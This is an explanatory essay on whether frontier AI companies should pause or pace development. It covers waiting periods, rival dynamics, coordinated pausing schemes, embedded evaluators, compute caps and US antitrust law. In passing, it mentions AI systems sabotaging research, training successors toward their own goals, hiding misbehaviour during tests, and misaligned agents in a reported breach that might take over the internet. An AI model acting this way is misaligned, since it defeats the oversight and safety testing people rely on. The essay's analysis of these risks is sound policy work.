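|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians too. The lower row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The upper row assumes the 14-day wait stays in place throughout the period in which AI takes over research.

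In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The delay grows with distance because every new model brings another wait. Suppose that each model takes as much research as a company could do in 120 days at today's speed, and that each new model doubles the speed of research:

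| New model | Time to build it with no wait | Time to build it with a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 days | 120 days |
| Second | 60 days | 67 days |
| Third | 30 days | 37 days |
| Fourth | 15 days | 22 days |
| Total | 225 days | 246 days |

Each 14-day wait delays research by only seven days, because research continues at half speed during the wait. If each new model made research only a quarter faster, the same wait would delay it by less than three days.

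In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the promise would add up to 84 days of delay, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. He assumes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model it can no longer control, and that nothing happens during each 14-day wait. He considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

A longer wait would do more. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that any model a company uses to help with AI research should have finished training at least nine months earlier. It noted that the rule has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest, which is also when the danger is greatest. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the AI's own goals.

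A company also has to decide which models the wait applies to. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic itself judges whether a model does. A series of small updates might never trigger the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version, then wait a fixed number of days before using it for anything except safety testing. The rule would cover any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Testers would also have time to look for faults that take days or weeks to appear, a benefit the estimates of delay leave out.

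### When a rival takes over

All of these figures describe how quickly a developer that follows the rule could advance. A rival without a waiting period could still reach either milestone first, even if the developer stopped completely.

Suppose the leading developer is due to reach a dangerous level of capability in month 12, and its closest rival in month 15. If the leader stops today for good, the stop delays the first dangerous system by at most three months, unless it also slows the rival down.

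The gain could easily be smaller. Some of the leader's researchers might join the rival, and the leader's customers might switch to it, giving the rival more money for computing. Cloud companies could also rent the rival the computers that the leader no longer needs.

| Rival's pace after the stop | When the rival gets there | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | Month 16.7 | 4.7 months |
| Unchanged | Month 15 | 3 months |
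| 10% faster | Month 13.6 | 1.6 months |
| 25% faster | Month 12 | None |
| 40% faster | Month 10.7 | 1.3 months lost |

A stop backfires if it speeds up the rival by more than the lead divided by the time the leader had left. Here that threshold is three months divided by 12 months, or 25%. With a six-week lead, it would be 12.5%.

The halts of 2026 are weak evidence of how large this effect would be, because they were short and both companies kept selling their products. The effect probably depends on how a company stops. Closing down would release all its staff and resources at once. Irving proposes that a company stop but keep its staff and move them to alignment research and products, which should leave much less for a rival to take.

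If the leader stopped, a rival that copies it might slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic depend much less on copying, so if one of them stopped, the other two would probably slow down less.

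A temporary stop can gain the full three months. If the leader stops for three months and then resumes, it reaches the dangerous level in month 15, at the same time as its rival. A longer stop puts the rival ahead and adds nothing to the direct gain.

Stopping later would give the rival less time to use what the leader gives up. If the leader stopped in month 9, it would be three months from the dangerous level and the rival would be six months away. If the rival then became 25% faster, it would reach that level in month 13.8, so the stop would gain 1.8 months instead of nothing. But a company that plans to stop late has less room for error. Westover compares this to braking near the edge of a cliff with brakes that may work less well than the driver expected.

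If the developer that stops wasn't going to be the first to reach the dangerous level, stopping gains no time directly, because another developer would still get there on the same date. But nobody knows who would be first. Suppose three developers will each reach that level within the same six-month window, independently and with every date equally likely. On average, the first gets there one and a half months into the window. If any one of them stops, that average becomes two months, a delay of about two weeks.

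### Does a lone pause only change the front-runner?

Anthropic made its case against pausing alone in *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. They accept that a single company could pause immediately, but argue that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in *What's Happening Now*). According to Coinlive, they add that a lone slowdown could leave everyone less safe if less cautious developers catch up. They would prefer a coordinated pause by several leading developers in different countries.

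Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, so it had a strong financial interest in a conclusion that let it keep training. The argument still deserves consideration, and people outside the company also make it. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that precautions require time and money, so only a company with a lead can take them. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up, and then no company would have time for precautions.

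The value of the extra time depends on how much more careful the leader is than its rivals. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests that Amodei might see an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those estimates, a permanent stop by Anthropic would raise the risk from 20% to 40%, so it would reduce the overall risk only if the few months gained cut the rival's risk by more than half. If the rival is just as careful as Anthropic, any useful safety work in those months would be enough.

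Critics reply that a three-month delay has value if people spend it on alignment. In Irving's version of a lone pause, the company would move its capability researchers to safety work and resume training if no one else paused. Resuming would limit the risk of being overtaken, and the company would have done some alignment research even if no rival or government followed. It could also publish that research, which would help whichever developer took the lead.

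A developer could do a useful amount of research in a few months, at least on problems with a clear measure of success. Anthropic's AI agents made fast progress on one such problem, supervising stronger models, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production models.

A few months are much less likely to be enough to make superintelligence safe. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and would probably need international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. One developer's stop would buy much less time than either of these, unless it led others to stop as well.

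The writer Scott Alexander prefers a different use of the lead, which he calls "plan C". The more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. In the example above, the leader would keep going until month 12 and spend the next three months on safety. This gives it the same three months as stopping today, but with more capable models to study. The AI Futures Project also thinks time gained late is worth more, partly because smarter AI can help with alignment.

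That advantage exists only if the lead lasts until the company needs it, and racing to keep the lead may use up time that everyone would otherwise have had. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance. In both, he argues, people who believe they are the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before anyone else can.

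A company that paused and fell to second might also keep more influence over the industry's standards than Anthropic's argument implies. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

Some critics don't think the decision depends mainly on how many months a stop would buy. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that a developer needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Being safer than the company that would take its place could be such a reason, but the developer would need better evidence for that than its own opinion of its rivals.

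## Would rivals and governments follow a developer that stopped?

In arguing against pausing alone, Anthropic assumes that its rivals would carry on. If they slowed down too, or governments made them, a stop could gain years instead of months. In June 2026, some safety advocates argued that stopping would make people take the danger more seriously than any warning has, and would show whether rivals meant what they said about slowing down together.

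The events of 2026 give this argument limited support. The leaders of the main American developers endorsed a slower pace in September, but alarming incidents seem to have influenced them more than any rival's halt did. The US government responded with a voluntary accord.

### Why people might believe a stop

AI companies have warned about their own technology for years and kept building it. Listeners can easily dismiss the warnings, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it and may help a company get the regulation it wants. Stopping would be harder to dismiss, because a company that stopped would lose sales, staff and its competitive position, and few companies would give those up for publicity.

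Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a company sincerely believes its AI could kill everyone. If a sincere company would issue a warning 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, hearing a warning should raise their estimate only to 39%. If a sincere company would stop training 10% of the time and an insincere one 1% of the time, seeing it stop should raise their estimate to 81%.

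Advocates differ on how much a company should give up. Under one proposal, which builds on a 2025 planning paper by Joshua Clymer among others, a frontier developer would close and announce that it doesn't want to build the thing that kills us all. Its author doubts that this would lead to a coordinated slowdown or sensible regulation, but still prefers it to racing while doing a little safety research. Under another proposal, Anthropic would stop capability work for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders check, and invite its rivals to join. Developers further behind, such as Meta and the Chinese companies, probably couldn't catch up much in that time.

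Supporters see a small precedent in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded to the model by calling for a German AI safety institute. But the model's hacking ability was alarming in itself, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's restraint contributed to that response.

### What rivals have said about stopping

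Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has come closest to promising to pause. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought only the signatories would stop, when the whole world needed to, including China.

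Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been vaguer. In March 2026, protesters outside several AI companies asked the companies' leaders to commit to pausing if the others did. A month later, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he didn't mention a pause. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in another post that year, he and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

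On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. But by November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His promise to stop if he came to think safe AI impossible doesn't depend on what rivals do.

None of these statements commits anyone to follow a single developer. Hassabis was answering a question about every other company, so if Anthropic stopped, he could still cite OpenAI or China as a reason to continue. But rivals would have one fewer company to wait for and could no longer say that nobody was willing to go first.

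### Objections and replies

Critics expect rivals to exploit a stop. A competitor could tell customers that AI has become so powerful that another company lost its nerve, and that the competitor's own safety methods are better. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar case. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. When OpenAI announced a halt four days later, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a halt. Advocates of stopping reply that a rival would have to explain to its staff, the public and the government how it can do safely what the other company couldn't. That would be much harder if the company that stopped had published what went wrong.

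People might also think the company stopped because it was losing. A struggling company has other reasons to stop, so suppose an insincere one would stop 5% of the time instead of 1%. In the earlier example, a stop would then raise people's estimate only to 46%. The signal is therefore most convincing from a financially healthy company near the front. Anthropic would qualify, having just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

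If the company closed, US officials who consider AI important to the military might demand its model weights, chips and research, then hand them to another contractor. The person who proposed closing thought there was perhaps an even chance of this, but hadn't considered it in detail. Another supporter replied that most of the benefit would come from the researchers no longer working on capabilities, and seizing the weights wouldn't undo that. The government would also have less reason to intervene if the company kept serving its existing models.

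Investor lawsuits are probably a smaller obstacle to closing for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh more than profit. Getting a board to agree may be harder. Supporters of closing looked for a company that had shut down because its product was dangerous and found none, even in tobacco. The nearest case they found was the clothing company Patagonia, which stayed in business after its owners gave 98% of its shares to a climate nonprofit in 2022.

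A final worry is that safety research would lose its funding and its access to the best models. Most of this damage would come from closing the company. A company that only halted frontier training would still have its sales, and it might negotiate access to rivals' newer models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which suggests researchers would have plenty to study for a year or two. In a longer stop, sales would fall as rivals improved, and findings about the old models might not apply to the new ones.

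### A fictional pause, and why evidence matters

On 1 April 2026, a supporter of pausing published a fictional news report in which Anthropic decides to stop training new models. The company says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate for models at this capability level". Within two days, AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion and five governments call for emergency negotiations. Even in the story, no rival stops, and the fictional Altman praises Anthropic's conscience while inviting its staff to join OpenAI.

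Several readers found the governments' reaction in the story implausible because the company gives no evidence of danger. One wrote that they would consider a real company irrational if it did this. Another thought the story misread Anthropic, which has said since 2023 that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, it must develop compelling evidence of this. The author conceded that governments would probably take longer to respond than in the story, and put the chance of adequate legislation after such a pause below 50%.

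In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" but published no proof. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

One critic of the story described a pause that would be harder to dismiss. The company would find that several independent arguments for its model's safety had failed at the same time, and would spend weeks trying to fix the problem. Outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute would review the evidence. The company would privately find out whether other developers had seen the same signs, then present its case to them and to Congress, with a draft policy ready.

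This sequence takes time that a developer may not have. In the critic's version, the company starts with a two-month lead and has used half of it before deciding to pause. It might also have to withhold some of its evidence, since details of how a model became dangerous could help someone else build one. And if a model hides its misbehaviour during tests, clear evidence may not appear until it is too late to act. But if the developer stops before it has that evidence, it may not persuade anyone to follow.

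### Did anyone follow the halts of 2026?

No developer closed or ended frontier training in 2026, so nobody has tested whether rivals and governments would follow one that did. The smaller halts, and the statements around them, offer some evidence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that Mythos can find and exploit hidden security flaws |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause mechanism |
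| By mid-July | US officials have improvised rules twice, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach; it halts some training around this time |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees publish their letter on pacing |
| 14 August | Anthropic says that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its halt and new safety practices |
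| About 1 September | Anthropic discloses a halt of its own |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing, and the heads of rival developers agree |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model |

Anthropic probably did not copy OpenAI in August, although the table might suggest it did. Anthropic's halt had lasted several weeks and was mostly over when the company announced it, so it probably began before OpenAI's announcement. Similar incidents at both companies are enough to explain both halts.

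Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face breach, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. He fears that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He doesn't give OpenAI's decision to halt training as a reason, so if his account is right, the halt may have had little to do with his change of mind.

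The endorsements on 12 September came within nine hours of Amodei's essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

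This was a real change in what rivals would say publicly, and it happened without any developer stopping. It also required little of them. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting, and the essay's only immediate commitment was that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman gave up more when he said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported four days later that the rivals would find it harder to put their agreement into practice.

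David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. That night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. Like the case for stopping, his challenge treats a voluntary sacrifice as the test of whether a company means what it says.

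Both companies later halted or delayed some training, OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November. Anthropic wants other companies to delay too, and the day after its announcement, Gangwar (2026) asked whether any would in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The delay was a weaker signal than it looks, because Anthropic's shares rose on the news and a company that cared only about money would accept a delay with that result.

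Governments had started to act before any of the halts, in response to what the models could do. The Trump administration began acting as a gatekeeper after the Mythos disclosure in April, and fears about cyberattacks drove its two rounds of improvised regulation that summer, as Axios reported.

The calls to slow down didn't change the administration's basic position. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. The accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open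 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

These steps might make a later slowdown easier, but none of them is itself a slowdown. Their causes are also hard to separate, because in the same few weeks an Anthropic researcher resigned in public, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and members of Congress facing elections in November saw that voters were worried about AI. The evidence suggests that governments respond to AI capabilities and incidents, but there is much less evidence about how they would react if a leading company gave up its competitive position.

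### How likely would others have to be to follow?

Stopping can lower the overall risk of catastrophe even if the developer isn't confident that others will follow. In a hypothetical case, the risk is 15% if the developer continues, 20% if it stops and nobody follows, and 5% if its stop leads to a general slowdown. Stopping then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if others follow and raises it by 5 if nobody does, so it lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being followed is above one third. The overall risk from stopping is 18.5% if that chance is 10%, and 12.5% if it is 50%.

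The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change:

| What changes | Developer continues | Stops, nobody follows | General slowdown | Chance of being followed must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 15% | 20% | 5% | 33% |
| The developer is more careful | 10% | 20% | 5% | 67% |
| The developer is less careful | 18% | 20% | 5% | 13% |
| Rivals are much more dangerous | 15% | 30% | 5% | 60% |
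| Rivals are only slightly more dangerous | 15% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| A slowdown nearly removes the risk | 15% | 20% | 1% | 26% |
| A slowdown helps only a little | 15% | 20% | 12% | 63% |

Near the starting values, the developer's estimate of its own risk affects the threshold most. Raising that estimate by one percentage point lowers the threshold by almost seven points. A one-point increase in the risk if nobody follows raises the threshold by about four points, and a one-point increase in the risk after a slowdown raises it by about two. Relying so heavily on the developer's estimate is awkward, because a company is poorly placed to judge its own carefulness.

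The example also leaves out partial success. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a general slowdown, a 30% chance that one rival slows down and the risk falls to 12%, and a 50% chance that nobody follows. The overall risk is then 14.6%, slightly below the 15% from continuing, even though the chance of a general slowdown is well under one third.

A developer could lower the threshold by making its stop reversible. Geoffrey Irving's version lets the company resume if no one else pauses. Suppose the company loses only part of its lead in a failed pause, so that the risk rises to 16% instead of 20%. The chance of being followed then needs to exceed only 9%. But a pause that is easy to reverse is a weaker signal. If closing had a 20% chance of starting a general slowdown and a short pause had a 10% chance, the risk would still be lower with the pause, at 14.9% compared with 17%.

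On these numbers, pausing is only slightly better than carrying on. A critic of unilateral pauses thinks that one company's pause is very unlikely to start a global one, and that a company could credibly try only once. If so, the developer should time its pause carefully, and the best time may be just after an incident that has also frightened its rivals.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

The same argument applies to individuals. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked researchers at the leading developers to consider whether they want to be part of an effort that may push humanity "towards the brink". Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, and has worked on AI's risks since ChatGPT appeared. He thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal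 of making the next model easier to ship.

Companies say they continue because someone less careful would take their place, and employees often give the same reason for staying. Bengio rejects the companies' argument because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. He admits that staff have real reasons to stay, including better information and more resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

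Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September over the risk of extinction had already attracted more attention than most company warnings. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), and chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important colleagues who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). To draw this much attention, the warning may therefore have needed both someone willing to leave and people inside who could confirm that the concern was widely shared.

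In early October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI developers should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Departures can also put pressure on a company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. If Freedman is right, the prospect of more resignations helped cause one of the year's few real halts.

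That gives staff some reason to threaten to resign before doing so. An employee who says which decision would make them resign can still influence that decision, but after they leave, the company has one fewer person who might object. The threat works only if some people carry it out. If all the worried researchers left at once, they would send a much stronger signal but leave the company with the staff who worry least.

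## Can competing developers agree to stop together?

A developer that stops alone can only hope that others will follow. Under an agreement, each company would have its rivals' promise to stop before it stopped, and could check that they kept it. By December 2026, the leading American developers had given outside evaluators access and were planning a joint standards body, but they had not agreed to stop anything. A joint pause is difficult to design and may be illegal in the United States.

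### What an agreement has to settle

Anthropic came closest to making an offer. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that if developers could verify each other's compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier did the same. It also wanted assurance that no bad actor could use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret, a condition quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. The offer commits Anthropic to little for now, because "expect" is weaker than a promise and the verification systems don't exist yet, although Anthropic said it would help to build them.

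Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sets out Anthropic's other requirements for a pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic accepts that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous.

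Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed a way to fill in most of these blanks in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a failed safety test triggers the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
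3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The tests would have to be accurate, because one failure can stop several companies. Suppose five developers each test four safe models a year, and each model has a 2% chance of wrongly failing. If any failure stops everyone, there is a 33% chance of at least one needless pause each year. Making the tests harder to fail would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through.

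"Similar" is also hard to define. If it means models with the same design, a rival could carry on by pointing to small differences. If it means models with the same abilities, work on almost every leading model might have to stop at once, because the leading companies' models are so close in ability.

The rule for when to restart training matters as much as the rule for when to stop. If the companies set the safety thresholds in advance, an impatient developer can't argue for lower ones halfway through the pause. But a new danger may need a test that nobody has written yet, so someone would still have to judge whether the precautions are good enough.

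Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in how firmly they bind developers. The last column gives Felstead's view of how likely each version is to break American antitrust law.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | Considerable |
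| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them to pause when any model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| Pausing requirement | Obeying a law that makes them pause | None |

A voluntary pause is the easiest kind to start and to abandon. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

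### Checking that the others have stopped

In his first pacing essay, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address the problem of verification. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training process. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

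Both companies have since let evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, including METR, that each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

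Evaluators with an employee's access could presumably see which training runs are using the company's computers, which models its researchers use, and what staff say about both. That would make a large training run hard to hide. If evaluators had a 20% chance of noticing a secret run each month, they would have a 74% chance of catching one that lasted six months. With a 5% monthly chance, they would catch it only 26% of the time. Small experiments are harder to detect because they finish sooner and look more like ordinary work.

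Evaluators have several blind spots:

- They can't see computers that the company rents secretly or that a partner runs for it.
- They can't stop researchers from thinking of better training methods and saving them for later.
- They may not be able to tell whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable, since some work does both.
- They can see nothing at a company that hasn't let them in, which includes China's developers.

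Rivals also depend on what evaluators are free to publish. An evaluator might be certain that a company had broken a pause but unable to reveal the evidence because doing so would expose trade secrets. Sharing one evaluator across all the companies would help, because that evaluator could confirm that all had stopped without passing on details. METR is present at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it close to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but the role Amodei describes doesn't include the power to order a pause.

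### Capping research or blocking dangerous models

Many people who oppose a full pause support pacing but disagree on how to do it. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" in practice, so opponents attack things supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits that wouldn't appear. Two of the main proposals are to cap the computing power developers use to make AI more capable, and to block any model its developer can't show to be safe.

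Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project make the case for a cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The company would then move computing away from capabilities research. Their illustration looks like this, with rounded figures:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
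|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up something more lasting.

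A cap set as a percentage loosens over time, because companies keep adding computers. A company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its computing would be back to its original amount of research computing once its total computing had grown 4.3-fold. If the total triples every year, that takes about 16 months. Westover suggests a stricter limit on research computing, either 10% of what companies were using at the end of 2026 or zero. Even a fixed limit wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the same computers.

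Under the other approach, a developer would have to present a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the developer would have to halt until it had dealt with their concerns. Lifland says Amodei prefers a similar rule, which would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

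Requiring a safety case has an advantage over a cap, which slows safe and dangerous work alike. The requirement stops a developer only while it cannot show that its model is safe, so a developer that can make its model safe in a month loses only a month.

Westover doubts it would work today, because nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others. If a bad test result can halt development, companies also have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one.

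Westover also thinks safety cases make coordination harder, because rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, when things become dangerous. A cap takes effect immediately and sets a number that everyone can check. This seems an advantage for an agreement between companies that don't trust each other, although they would still argue about which work counts as capabilities research.

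Waiting periods are another option. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

Another economic model casts some doubt on how much a cap adds. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where a company should get extra computing power for safety research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one percentage point more. But Gan limits how much customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed, so the model would capture little of any benefit from a long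 slowdown. Larsen and Dean want a long slowdown, and their illustration gives customers more computing power. So Gan's result is better evidence for giving safety research more computing power than against a cap.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a major US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

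Agreements to restrict output usually belong to this second group. If three car makers agreed to build fewer cars, a court wouldn't consider whether there were too many cars on the road. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

A court might still apply the rule of reason. Felstead notes that judges sometimes do so when they have little experience of a type of arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. But the developers would then have to show a benefit that the court accepts, and safety may not count.

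The main obstacle to such an agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, and defended the ban by arguing that such competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition gives better results. A developer who said that racing to build AI is too dangerous would make much the same argument.

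Felstead sees some room to distinguish the cases. Harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never dealt with the companies, so a court might be more lenient toward a pause if failed tests triggered it and outsiders monitored it.

The better a pause is designed, the easier it is to prove that the companies agreed to it. Anyone who sues under section 1 must show such an agreement, which is often hard when competitors have only behaved alike. The terms of an effective pause would be proof, because they would include a commitment to stop, a duty to notify rivals, a system for checking on them and a penalty for cheating. If the companies left these out to protect themselves in court, each would have much less reason to trust the others.

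OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause could have the same problem. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. Working out the terms could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

Like the federal government, state attorneys general and private customers can sue a company. If they win, they can recover three times the losses. If a court found that a pause had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the $240 million in losses would become $720 million in damages.

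There are several ways to reduce the risk:

| Route | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Tell developers which kinds of cooperation federal agencies would accept | Doesn't stop states or customers from suing |
| Business review letter | Give the Justice Department's view of one specific proposal | The same, and each new proposal needs its own letter |
| Changing the law on joint research | Guarantee the rule of reason and end triple damages | The current law excludes agreements that restrict output |
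| Exemption for sharing information | Protect developers that share safety findings, as a 2015 law does for cyberthreats | Wouldn't cover an agreement to stop |
| Law that requires a pause | Remove the problem, since companies would be obeying the law | Congress would have to pass it |

Federal agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

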